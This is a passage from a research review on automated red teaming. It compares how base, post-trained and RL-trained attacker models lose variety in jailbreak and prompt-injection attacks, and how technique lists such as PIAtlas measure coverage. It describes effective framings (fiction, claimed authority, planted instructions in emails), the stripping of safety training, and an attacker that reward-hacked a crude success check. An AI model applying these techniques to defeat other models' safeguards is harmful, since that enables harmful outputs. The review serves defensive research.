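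The web now contains a great deal of text written by assistants, which also makes it harder to call this an effect of pretraining. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have seen more assistant-like text in pretraining. If so, part of what looks like a habit of human writing comes from the post-training of earlier models, passed on through the data. None of these studies examined the pretraining text closely enough to tell.

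Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the clearest example of post-training creating a preference that the starting model lacked. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism against collectivism. For each of six scales, they fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end or the other. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before the end of the first pass through the data. This happened for both ends of every scale, even when the starting model had leaned the other way. The trained preference also carried over to subjects left out of training and to answers in the models' own words.

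This result can be reconciled with the sandwich experiment. All of Dierking and colleagues' training examples pushed in the same direction, whereas the sandwich was one example in about a thousand. A model's choice between two plausible answers is also easier to shift than the images it invents, and at least one of their models, GPT-4.1 mini, had already been trained as an assistant. The experiments suggest that the amount and consistency of the training signal determine whether a new preference displaces an old one, and that "amplified, not introduced" applies when the signal is weak.

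Dierking and colleagues found a second loss, which may matter more to people who use models for search: as training went on, the models also got worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. This was mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested side, and only a small part was due to unwillingness. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the ability and left the default preference mostly in place. If the same happens with ways of attacking a model, an instruction to try something unusual will work less well on a heavily trained assistant, and a count of its unprompted outputs would not reveal the problem.

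### Counting only outputs of adequate quality

All of this treats variety as good in itself. Shypula and colleagues object that random tokens would be the most varied output of all, and nobody wants them. They propose to count only outputs that are both valid and different in meaning:

effective semantic diversity = (number of distinct valid outputs) / (number of outputs)

To apply this without a human or model as judge, they asked for computer programs. Each of 108 prompts described input data and let the model decide what to do with it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without error and returns something. Two programs have the same meaning if they give identical results on all the test inputs, even if their code differs.

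A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 run, and all 8 do different things. Its score is 8/32, or 0.25. A preference-tuned model also writes 32 programs, of which 28 run, but those 28 do only 14 different things. Its score is 14/32, or 0.44. The preference-tuned model scores higher, even though half of its working programs are redundant, because far more of its programs run.

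Shypula and colleagues compared base, supervised and preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with 32 programs per prompt. Preference-tuned models were 2.3 standard deviations less diverse than base models by embedding distance, but 1.3 standard deviations more diverse by effective semantic diversity. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than models with supervised fine-tuning only. Preference training made the models' valid programs more alike, but it also led them to produce so many more valid programs that the total number of different ones rose.

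The ranking also held for stories, where GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. This result is less convincing because GPT-4.1 mini is itself an assistant, and if it gives lower ratings to odd or rough writing, it will penalise base models for what they are better at.

The program results have a different problem. Alongside the simple count, Shypula and colleagues define a score that compares programs in pairs. As printed, the formula counts a working program and a broken one as fully different, so a model that wrote 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken ones would score 0.52 despite finding only one working program. This makes effect sizes based on the formula hard to interpret. The formula for stories does not have this flaw, and the story and program results agree in direction despite their different weaknesses.

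The result also depends on the number of attempts, which the measure fixes. In the made-up case, the base model scores lower because three quarters of its 32 attempts fail. If failures are easy to discard and the base model keeps finding new programs at the same rate, it will match the tuned model's 14 after 56 attempts. It may then overtake the tuned model if the latter has begun to repeat itself. Shypula and colleagues raise the same question about larger samples but leave it open. Their measure therefore suits a search limited to a few attempts, but it could mislead someone who has an automatic judge and can run thousands.

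Which outputs count as valid also depends on the task. Off-topic attacks and incoherent hypotheses are useless, but a clumsy, unpleasant message may be a good attack, and a quality threshold taken from ordinary chat would exclude it.

### From metaphors to attacks and ideas

The experiments above used random numbers, metaphors and toy programs, which differ considerably from the three uses where diversity matters here: red teaming, writing test questions and generating research ideas. A direct test would run the base and post-trained versions of one model on one of these tasks and compare the range of their outputs. We found no such study, so the results above apply to these uses only by inference.

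The comparison closest to automated red teaming is in *BARE* (2025), a paper about using base models to write training data. The base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 70B each wrote 500 messages for a collection of 20 internet discussion groups. The base model's messages covered 19 of the groups and the assistant's covered 14 (a caption in the paper gives 60%, which would be 12). The base model's output was also more varied in every other kind of data except one, where it had copied phrases from the examples in its prompt. These results are encouraging for base models because writing realistic messages on many subjects is similar to writing test questions. However, they come from only one pair of models, and covering a topic is easier than finding a fault in a model.

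*ASTPrompter* (2024) included an untuned base model among its baseline attackers. Its comparison plots how natural the attack prompts read against how often they drew an unsafe reply, but does not show how much the attacks differed. The other such model had extra training on prompts that elicit toxic text, so it was not an assistant either.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested a new training method by measuring the variety of outputs on tasks that include proposing scientific hypotheses. The model it calls its base is Qwen3-8B after post-training, so the reported gains don't show whether Qwen3 before post-training would have done as well or better.

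An experiment on attacker models would also have to account for refusal, because a diversity score is meaningless if a model produces no attacks. *AutoRed* (2025) tried different assistants in its attack-writing system. Mistral 7B Instruct produced 4,512 attacks that passed the quality filter, and Llama 3 8B Instruct produced none. The paper attributes this to stronger safety training in the Llama model, but the two models come from different families, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

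*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that researchers usually avoid the problem by picking attackers with little safety training. Its experiments instead compared attackers that had all been fine-tuned to stop refusing. This additional fine-tuning, on a narrow set of examples, could change how varied the attacks are. A fair test would need at least the base model, the released assistant, and the assistant with its refusals removed. It would also need a control, which would be a copy of the base model given the same extra training.

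## Experiments that train an attacker for success alone

Attack success rises steeply in all the experiments that reward an attacker for each successful attack. The loss of variety differs more between experiments, partly because researchers measured variety differently and partly because one group kept supplying its attacker with outside ideas.

### The first trained attacker

Perez and colleagues trained a copy of Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, to ask questions that would make a chatbot reply offensively. They first fine-tuned it on questions that had already worked, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that grew with a classifier's confidence that the reply was offensive. Because they expected the attacker to end up asking a single question, they added a KL penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model.

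The penalty has weight α and the reward term has weight 1 − α. The ratio α/(1 − α) takes the place of β in the formula for the optimum, so a lower α lets the attacker optimize more strongly for reward.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 3.7% | 0.42 | 70.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 0.50 | 61.6% |
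| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.40 | 13.9% | 0.52 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 0.79 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.30 | 42.3% | 0.84 | 23.3% |
| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 0.49 | 69.1% |

With the strongest penalty (α = 0.40), the attacker did about as well as the human testers and repeated itself only slightly more. Most of the loss in diversity came when α fell to 0.35, where success doubled and the share of distinct three-word sequences fell by almost half. At 0.30, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot so often replied offensively when asked what it would do if nobody could see it.

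Perez and colleagues also raised the success rate without training the attacker, by putting earlier questions into its prompt as examples and favouring those that had worked. With this method, the success rate of a smaller attacker with 7 billion parameters rose from 4.3% to 13.4%, while its Self-BLEU barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.34. But the share of its questions that were themselves offensive rose from 5% to 36%. The questions had become more alike in being offensive, which Self-BLEU does not measure because it only compares wording.

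Gopher was a base model, so this attacker collapsed without any prior alignment. More recent experiments mostly start from assistants, so they measure the variety lost during attacker training but not any that alignment had already removed. None of the groups discussed here gave the same attacker training to a base model and its assistant version, a comparison that would show whether starting from an aligned model makes the attacks less varied.

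### Steep gains from one kind of framing

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained three Qwen assistants to attack GPT-4.1. Their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the attacker write several attacks on the same goal and scores each one against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

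Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 8 of 16 attacks succeed and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. If seven of the successes present the request as fiction and the eighth uses another technique, all eight get the same advantage, so the update contains seven examples that reinforce fiction and only one that reinforces the other technique.

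The reward in this study included slightly more than success. GPT-4.1 also acted as judge, scoring how fully the target's reply met the harmful goal. A second score, with half the weight, measured whether the attack message kept to the goal, followed the strategy in the attacker's instructions and read coherently. Neither score rewarded variety, and the second may have discouraged it by marking down attacks that departed from the given strategy.

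The table shows the percentage of goals on which GPT-4.1 failed. The goals come from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests.

| Attacker | AdvBench, before → after | HarmBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one message | 15.8 → 72.5 | 29.0 → 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, conversation | 27.5 → 90.0 | 37.0 → 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one message | 23.3 → 79.1 | 33.0 → 79.5 |
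| Qwen2.5-14B, conversation | 59.1 → 90.0 | 60.0 → 91.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with written reasoning, one message | 0.0 → 79.1 | 0.5 → 71.0 |

The 14B attacker's single messages also jailbroke three models it had never trained against, on 61% to 78% of goals, so it had not just exploited a quirk of GPT-4.1. But its messages had become very similar. In the samples Bullwinkel and colleagues print, it almost always presents the harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

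Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to training, though they did not measure how varied the attacks were beforehand. Their one printed example from the untrained 14B model is also a request for help with a novel. Some of the preference for fiction may therefore come from the untrained model or from the strategy in its instructions. They suggest training with several sets of instructions as a possible remedy, but did not try it.

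### Varied tokens, same technique

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's next token more predictable. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two existing methods for preventing this on the 14B attacker. The first, an entropy bonus, rewards less predictable tokens. They applied it only to the first five tokens of each attack, where they expected the attacker to settle on a strategy. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), estimates which tokens in an update raise entropy and which lower it, then rescales their effects so that they cancel out.

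The researchers trained three copies of the attacker for 200 steps, one with each of the two controls and one with neither, and collected eight attacks per goal from each copy.

| | No control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

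The entropy bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered the success rate by ten points. OPEFO changed very little, and its attacks used the same fictional framings as those from the attacker with no control.

A short calculation shows why less predictable tokens need not bring new techniques. If each attack uses one technique, the entropy of the attacker's output has two parts:

H(attack) = H(technique) + H(wording, given the technique)

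An attacker with one technique and 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. An attacker with ten equally likely techniques and 100 equally likely wordings of each has the same entropy, so an entropy bonus rewards both equally. Their rewards for success differ, because some techniques work more often than others, while two wordings of the same technique may work about equally well. The easiest way to get the bonus is therefore to reword the technique that already succeeds. Restricting the bonus to the opening tokens does not prevent this, because a message can begin in many ways and still use the same technique, such as asking for help with a novel.

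The entropy figures also suggest that predictable tokens were not the main problem. With OPEFO, entropy rose from 0.89 to 1.17. If the attacker with no control also started at 0.89, its entropy rose slightly, to 1.02, while its framings stayed narrow. Bullwinkel and colleagues show a steady fall in entropy in another run without a control, so falling entropy and narrowing framings may sometimes occur together. Raising the bonus's maximum weight from 0.10 to 0.15 did not help either, because entropy rose sharply and the attacks became incoherent.

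Bullwinkel and colleagues call the extra variety from the bonus superficial, but that judgement is open to dispute. With the bonus, the attacker presented its requests as documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancy work as well as novels. This is little change if every harmless pretext counts as one technique, but a finer classification could separate a consultant's credentials from a screenplay. The researchers also judged variety by reading samples, not by counting techniques, and trained only one attacker under each condition.

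### A reproduction with a measured starting point

Tava supplied the missing baseline. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but the instructions suggested no strategies, and the only reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The defender was Phi-4-mini, a small model that was also learning to resist. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker trained twice and the defender once, so the attacker received 24 updates. Tava ran the procedure three times with different random seeds.

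After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 AdvBench goals that it had not trained on. For goal b, let d_b be the mean embedding distance over the 28 possible pairs of its eight attacks. Attack Diversity Retention sums these distances over the goals before taking the ratio:

retention = Σ d_b(after training) / Σ d_b(before training)

In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so retention was 0.60. The measure excludes refusals, messages that are too short or too long, and any goal without at least two valid attacks both before and after training. The last rule removed one of the 26 goals.

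Before training began, Tava also set the conditions for declaring a loss of diversity. The whole 95% confidence interval for retention had to be below 0.75, and success on the first attempt had to have risen by at least ten points. Other conditions excluded attackers that had broken down. None of the three runs met all the conditions after round 4 or round 8, but all three did after round 12. The table describes the attackers after their last update.

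| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention (95% interval) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) |
| First-attempt success, before → after | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
| Near-duplicate share, before → after | 4.5% → 21.2% | 3.0% → 19.2% | 0% → 13.0% |
| Average length relative to the start | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Hypothetical framing among successes in training | 79% | 63% | 32% |

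The attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their spread within goals. In two runs, the attacks became more varied before the decline, with retention reaching 1.41 and 1.66 within two updates. This can happen when training favours techniques that were rare at the start. Retention first dropped below 0.75 between updates 10 and 12. In the first run, it later rose from 0.66 to 0.83 before falling again.

The mix of techniques changed as well. "Hypothetical framing", which includes fiction and thought experiments, accounted for none of the 20 successes before training, 14% of successes in the first three training batches and 63% in the last three. The zero is only weak evidence that the share was lower before training, because a technique with a true share of 14% would be absent from 20 successes about one time in twenty. The rise from 14% to 63% is based on 541 early and 5,616 late successes, so sampling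 error cannot explain it.

Both groups' attackers moved towards fiction, although their instructions, targets and judges differed. This is evidence that fiction works well against current models, but it is not conclusive because both groups used the same 14B assistant, which might be especially good at writing requests framed as fiction.

The shift to one family does not fully explain the loss of spread. By the end of the third run, hypothetical framing made up only 32% of successes and contextual manipulation (a harmless-looking backstory) made up 30%, yet this run lost as much embedding distance as the others. Normalised entropy over the families fell clearly only in the first run. The pooled late successes from all three runs have an entropy of 0.54, higher than the 0.38 of the 20 initial successes. Much of the measured loss must therefore have occurred within families, as the attacker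 settled on similar ways of carrying out each technique.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) support this reading in *CoFiBreak*, where they measured the similarity of attacks with known goals and techniques. With one encoder and one list of techniques, the average cosine was 0.72 for two attacks that shared both goal and technique, 0.65 when only the technique differed and 0.35 when only the goal differed. Tava was therefore right to compare attacks on the same goal, since differences in goal would otherwise outweigh all others. But even within a goal, technique accounts for a small part of the distance, so a retention of 0.63 does not mean that the attacker has lost 37% of its techniques.

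### Length, early stopping and missing comparisons

Training made Tava's attacks longer, and longer attacks tend to be closer together in the encoder's space, so length could explain part of the fall in retention. Tava checked this after the main analysis by comparing only pairs of similar average length. Retention rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, a loss of 28% to 32%. The confidence intervals were still below 1 but no longer below 0.75, so none of the runs would have passed the original test on this measure.

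The correction is incomplete for the first and third runs, where at least 92% of the late pairs fell into the longest of three length groups. That group has no upper limit, so lengths within it can still differ considerably. The second run is more informative because its attacks grew by only 16%, yet it lost slightly more spread than the other two. Length probably exaggerates the loss but is unlikely to have caused most of it.

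Tava stopped training partly for budget reasons, but also after seeing retention clearly below 0.75 in all three runs. Because retention fluctuated, stopping at such a moment can make the final loss look larger than it would at a time chosen in advance. The last check offers little independent confirmation, because 47% to 74% of its attacks were identical to ones from the previous checkpoint. Tava also never used the goals that the original plan had set aside for a final test.

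The training batches give a better idea of how much this matters. Each contained 1,536 attacks on 96 other goals, and diversity in the last three batches averaged 66% to 69% of its level in the first. The attacker had trained on these goals, so the batches can't replace a held-out test. But they show a loss of about a third, and they cover more attacks and a longer stretch of training than the final check, so the early stop seems to have changed the size of the result by a few points at most.

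The lack of comparison runs is a bigger limitation. In every run, Tava combined the success reward with a learning defender and four measures to keep training stable, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. This matters especially for the technique shares, which count only attacks that beat the current defender. If Phi-4-mini learned to refuse one family of attacks faster than another, the shares would change even if the attacker kept writing the same attacks.

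Attacks can become narrow even when the defender doesn't learn. Perez and colleagues' chatbot never changed, and GPT-4.1 stayed fixed in the entropy experiment. A defender that learns to resist the attacker's most common technique might even push the attacker towards others, in which case attacks would lose more diversity against a fixed target.

Attackers trained for success also differ in how varied their attacks are. Song and colleagues compared the diversity of several existing attackers on AdvBench, using embeddings with information about the goal removed. SEMA, which is trained for success alone and writes a whole conversation in advance, broke Llama 3.1 8B on 97% of goals within ten attempts. Its diversity score was 0.17, the lowest of the methods that attack through a conversation. TROJail, a trained attacker that Song and colleagues class as optimised mostly for success, had the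 highest score among the existing methods, 0.34, and broke the same target on 66% of goals. These systems differ in far more than their rewards, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap, but it does show that trained attackers aren't always the least varied.

### An attacker that receives varied instructions

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller loss of diversity. The researchers wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in ordinary language, including goals it had never trained on. They trained Qwen3-8B, an assistant with safety training, with GRPO and rewarded attacks that another model judged successful.

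The main difference from the earlier experiments was in the attacker's instructions. For each broad goal, Padmakumar and colleagues asked a much larger model for 100 specific examples and 20 ways of disguising the request, enough for 2,000 combinations. Each instruction contained one example and one disguise, and the training set had 36,220 instructions.

The attacker's success rate on the kinds of goal used in training rose from 33.89% to 85%. On new kinds, such as getting a model to write code that depends on non-existent software packages, it rose from 20.87% to 29.35%. Different judges scored the two sets, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the gain was about 51 points on the training kinds and less than 9 on the new ones. For some new goals, success peaked before the end of training, which Padmakumar and colleagues take as a sign that the attacker was adapting too closely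 to its training goals.

Successful attacks from the untrained model were still slightly more varied on average than those from the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied. This is evidence against the idea that every gain in success must reduce variety. The instructions probably explain this result. Padmakumar and colleagues observed that the trained attacker was likely to use the example and disguise it received. An attacker that follows 2,000 different suggestions will write different messages even if it would produce only one kind on its own. Their diversity score therefore reflects the whole system, including the larger model that wrote the suggestions. That may be all that matters to a red team, but it doesn't show how much variety the attacker itself had lost. Adding a reward for diversity gave mixed results.

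Their pilot experiments, which trained each attacker for a single goal, went worse. One attacker had to make the target write malware, and a program counted any reply that contained code as a success. The attacker learned to make vague requests for a security script, which earned the reward without eliciting anything clearly harmful. The narrow output came from a flaw in the scoring, and rewarding different wordings of the same vague request would not have fixed it.

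### Refusals before training

Refusals can leave an untrained attacker with almost no successes. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B had a success rate of 0.0% on AdvBench and 0.5% on HarmBench, far below the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B. It typically identified the request as adversarial in its written reasoning, deliberated at length and refused. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that stayed committed to the task, and refusals began to decrease after about ten training steps. Training therefore allowed this model to succeed on goals where it had almost always failed, regardless of how it affected the variety of techniques.

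Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a good attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-14B from which an earlier method, GRP-Obliteration, had removed the safety training. With a single message, this version succeeded on 22.5% of AdvBench goals, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary model and 79.1% after attacker training. The ordinary model evidently failed mostly because its attacks were weak, rather than because it refused.

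Refusals are also probably more common on some subjects than others. Owiredu-Ashley recorded three refusals from an attacker fine-tuned not to refuse, and all three concerned malicious code. During development, the same attacker also gradually drifted from its assigned goal in long conversations. It had been trained on single messages, and Owiredu-Ashley had to add an explicit instruction to stay on task. An encoder may make an off-goal message look like a novel attack, although the message no longer tests what the red team wanted to test.

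The treatment of refusals can raise or lower a diversity score. Suppose an attacker writes varied attacks on 13 of 26 goals and refuses the other 13. Excluding the refusals gives it a high score even though it attacked only half the goals. Including them lowers the score because the apologies are nearly identical, so training that only stops the refusals will seem to make the attacker more inventive. Tava's test guards against both errors by leaving refusals out of the distances and requiring valid attacks on at least 90% of goals.

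## Coverage of attack techniques and its effect on defences

Tava's attackers lost more than a third of their embedding spread, but that figure does not show which techniques they had stopped using. Some researchers now label the techniques in every successful attack and count how many different ones an attacker can use successfully. They do this because developers reuse successful attacks to test the next version of a model and train it to resist, and a model trained against only one technique may learn to recognise little else. This effect is harder to establish than the loss of variety in the attacks.

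Most of this research concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants an instruction in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while doing a job for its user. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys the instruction. A program can usually check this, for instance by checking whether the agent made the payment the attacker wanted.

### A list of techniques and an attacker that works through it

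Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, present PIAtlas, a list of injection techniques. They hold the attacker's request fixed (for example, that an email assistant send meeting notes to an outside address) and ask what else in the planted text the attacker could change to make the agent comply. They identify six things, each of which defines a class of techniques.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques |
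|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | 5 |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is | 8 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 4 |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 3 |

A technique is one way of making the change, and a sub-technique is a recognisable form it takes in real attacks. Claiming authority, for example, is a social engineering technique. Attacks often combine techniques, and the median template from public benchmarks uses three, drawn from two classes. The benchmarks researchers usually use to test agent defences cover only two to four of the six classes.

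AutoPI, an attacker by the same two researchers, works through the whole list of 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, it first tries one standard attack. It then has a model write an attack for each sub-technique, and reworks each failure up to three times. It stops at the first success, so it makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts.

Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI on AgentDojo, a benchmark whose 949 scenarios each pair a user's job with an attacker's goal. The target was an agent based on the open model Qwen3.6-35B, and they ran three rival attackers against it as well. PIMiner builds a library of strategies beforehand, Climbing the Hill (CtH) trains by reinforcement learning on increasingly resistant targets, and AutoDojo has a model improve its attacks without prior training. They also ran a version of AutoPI that does not use the list and spends all its attempts reworking the standard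 attack.

Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled the techniques in each successful attack. Each call included only the attack's text, not the attacker's identity or intended technique. A technique counted if at least two of the three calls identified it.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques found, of 34 | Average techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, whole list | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
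| AutoPI, reworking one attack | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (easier scenarios only) | 21 | 18.9 |

For the success rates, each attacker used about the same amount of compute, except AutoDojo, which used roughly three times as much. The technique counts come from longer runs of the three rival attackers.

AutoPI reached 91% of the techniques, and no other attacker passed 65%. CtH broke about twice as many scenarios but relied on a few methods. In more than 99% of its successes it claimed some kind of authority, and in 95% it argued that the agent had an obligation. The attackers that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained had settled on fiction, which hardly appears here, and PIMiner and CtH each had only one success in the entire scenario-framing class. The technique an attacker settles on therefore seems to depend on the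 target and the task.

All 34 techniques appear in at least one successful attack by AutoPI or a rival. Six appear only in AutoPI's successful attacks and three only in the rivals', so a tester who used only one attacker would have missed some techniques.

### How far the design explains the lead

AutoPI should do well on this measure because the same team wrote the list, built AutoPI to receive the definition of every entry, and scored all the attackers on that list, whereas the other attackers were designed to succeed as often as possible. Labelling from the text alone removes one source of bias, because AutoPI gets no credit for a technique that its model tried and failed to use. In 73% of the scenarios broken during the first pass through the list, the successful attack contained the sub-technique AutoPI had specified.

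When the two methods are compared on equal numbers of successes, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. The lead widens to 26.0 against 20.8 on scenarios that the standard attack could not break. PIMiner leads on IPI Arena, a second benchmark with 41 scenarios, where samples of eight successes contain 16.9 techniques for PIMiner and 8.8 for AutoPI. This is because a typical PIMiner attack there combines about five techniques, while a typical AutoPI attack combines fewer than two.

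This reversal exposes a weakness in the count, which includes every technique in a successful attack, even those that made no difference to the outcome. If an attack works because it claims authority but also appeals to the agent's sympathy, both techniques count as working. Rare labels are also unreliable, since one mislabelled success is enough to add a technique to an attacker's total. Claude's safety filter also blocked some of the labelling, which removed 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios on AgentDojo and may have reduced its coverage.

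AutoPI's abstract also reports 25% to 400% higher coverage of classes than competing attackers achieved against Claude Haiku 5.5. Each attacker succeeded only four to six times against that model, so this comparison means little.

The two versions of AutoPI give the cleanest evidence of a tradeoff between success rate and number of techniques, because they share a target and a model that writes the attacks. With 529 attempts each, the version that reworked one attack broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, and the version that used the list broke 42.9% using 31. In the first version, 99% of successes kept at least one technique from the attack it started with.

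### The same tradeoff in a different unit

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tradeoff in the earlier experiment comparing a refining search with an exploring one. The paper defines a vulnerability as a combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and a location for the planted text, so the same trick in a calendar and in an email counts twice.

ASPIRE divides the search between two planners. One proposes combinations that nobody has tried, and the other confirms and extends promising ones.

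| Planners in use | Success rate | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Extending only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

When the extending planner worked alone, it was confined to candidates that ASPIRE had identified by examining the agent's tools before running any attacks, so it did not start from known successes. Its low count may therefore reflect a short list of candidates as much as a preference for what works. The result for both planners together also needs care, because each planner can normally propose eight tests per round. If those quotas stayed the same, the combined search ran up to twice as many tests as either planner alone.

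All 96 vulnerabilities used only six methods, so ASPIRE's count grows mostly through new consequences and new places, which PIAtlas does not count. The choice between the two measures can change how diverse an attacker appears. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ran the search, the normalised entropy of its methods was almost the same as for the stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash (0.77 and 0.78), but the entropy of its consequences was 0.59, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

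Coverage can also change which defence looks better. PI-Guard, which filters suspicious text, lowered ASPIRE's success rate more than another defence, MELON, did on both benchmarks in the study. But MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while PI-Guard removed only 12.5%. Neither defence removed any of the six methods.

### What each measure gets wrong

Diversity scores based on wording or embeddings are easy to inflate. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) reports the effect of adding a diversity score to the reward for RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows the similarity between its attacks, so lower numbers should mean more variety.

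| Extra reward for | Similarity of wording | Similarity of embeddings | Similarity according to a model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Varied wording | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Distant embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |

When the researchers read the attacks, they found the same underlying strategy throughout, although these numbers suggested that the attacker had learned to vary its output with almost no downside. The attacker rewarded for varied wording had changed capital letters and swapped words, while the embeddings of its attacks had become more alike. The attacker rewarded for embedding distance had put an irrelevant question in front of the same core message. A model asked to judge similarity rated those padded attacks as almost entirely different, so a model's overall judgement of similarity is no more reliable than a formula.

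Embedding distance can also understate how varied attacks are. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that two attacks can have similar embeddings and still redirect an agent in different ways. The AutoPI experiments contain a likely example. In samples of equal size, AutoDojo's successful attacks included more techniques than those of the AutoPI version that reworked one attack (18.9 against 14.9), but their mean embedding distance was much smaller (0.26 against 0.41).

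The choice of encoder can also change which attacker appears more diverse. AutoPI's successes were slightly further apart than PIMiner's with an encoder instructed to represent rhetorical strategy, but PIMiner's were further apart with a second encoder that had no such instruction. The instructed encoder is also an imperfect substitute for a technique list. When Damianakis and Psounis grouped attack templates by its vectors, the groups agreed with the PIAtlas labels only about halfway between chance and a perfect match. The score can also change considerably depending on what the vectors represent. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports a diversity of 0.21 for one attacker's injections overall and 0.56 for their style.

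A technique list is harder to game because each entry counts only once, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating the same edit. Damianakis and Psounis argue that changing capitalisation or adding an irrelevant opening earns no credit because it leaves the technique unchanged. This is slightly too strong, since PIAtlas has entries for altered characters, rewording and burying an instruction in noise.

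The main fault of a fixed list is that it omits techniques nobody has listed. PIAtlas even hides them, because its rules assign any attack that fits no other class to instruction manipulation. A new kind of attack could therefore be recorded as a plain command. Damianakis and Psounis call their six classes a heuristic and have rules for adding more, but a new class must first recur in at least three independent public sources or incidents. They checked the list against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and needed no seventh class. This is good evidence that PIAtlas covers known attacks, but much weaker evidence that it covers attacks a capable model might invent.

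Coverage figures from different studies may not measure techniques. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) classifies harmful requests by 14 safety policies and eight languages, which gives 112 cells, and counts a cell as covered if more than 1,000 of 10,000 generated prompts succeed and differ sufficiently in wording. An attacker with one very reliable technique could cover all 112 cells while using only one of the 34 techniques in PIAtlas. Hu and colleagues recognise this problem and measure diversity separately by counting topic clusters among 1,000 successful prompts, but that count would not show whether the prompts all used the same technique.

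### Whether narrow attack data weakens a defence

He, Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that narrow attacks make poor training data. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to resist injections, using a set of fixed attacks plus new ones from RL-Hammer. The new attacks had clustered on two templates. After this training, the success rate of an attack family the model had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

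This experiment does not isolate the effect of adding narrow attacks to the training data, though Damianakis and Psounis cite it as a case where doing so did harm. The 25.7% is for the model before any defensive training, so the fixed attacks could also have contributed to the rise. The experiment also had no control model trained on an equal number of more varied attacks. The increase is small, at 21 extra successes in 420 cases. If the cases were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

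Other results from the same training were better. Average attack success across five families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, though this overstates the protection because two of the five families are the templates on which RL-Hammer's attacks had clustered. The success rate of an attacker that adapted to the defence also fell, from 57.5% to 40.0%. The training therefore gave some protection overall but may have weakened the model against one unfamiliar family. It also made the model less useful, as the share of ordinary tasks it completed without any attack fell from 61.9% to 49.5%.

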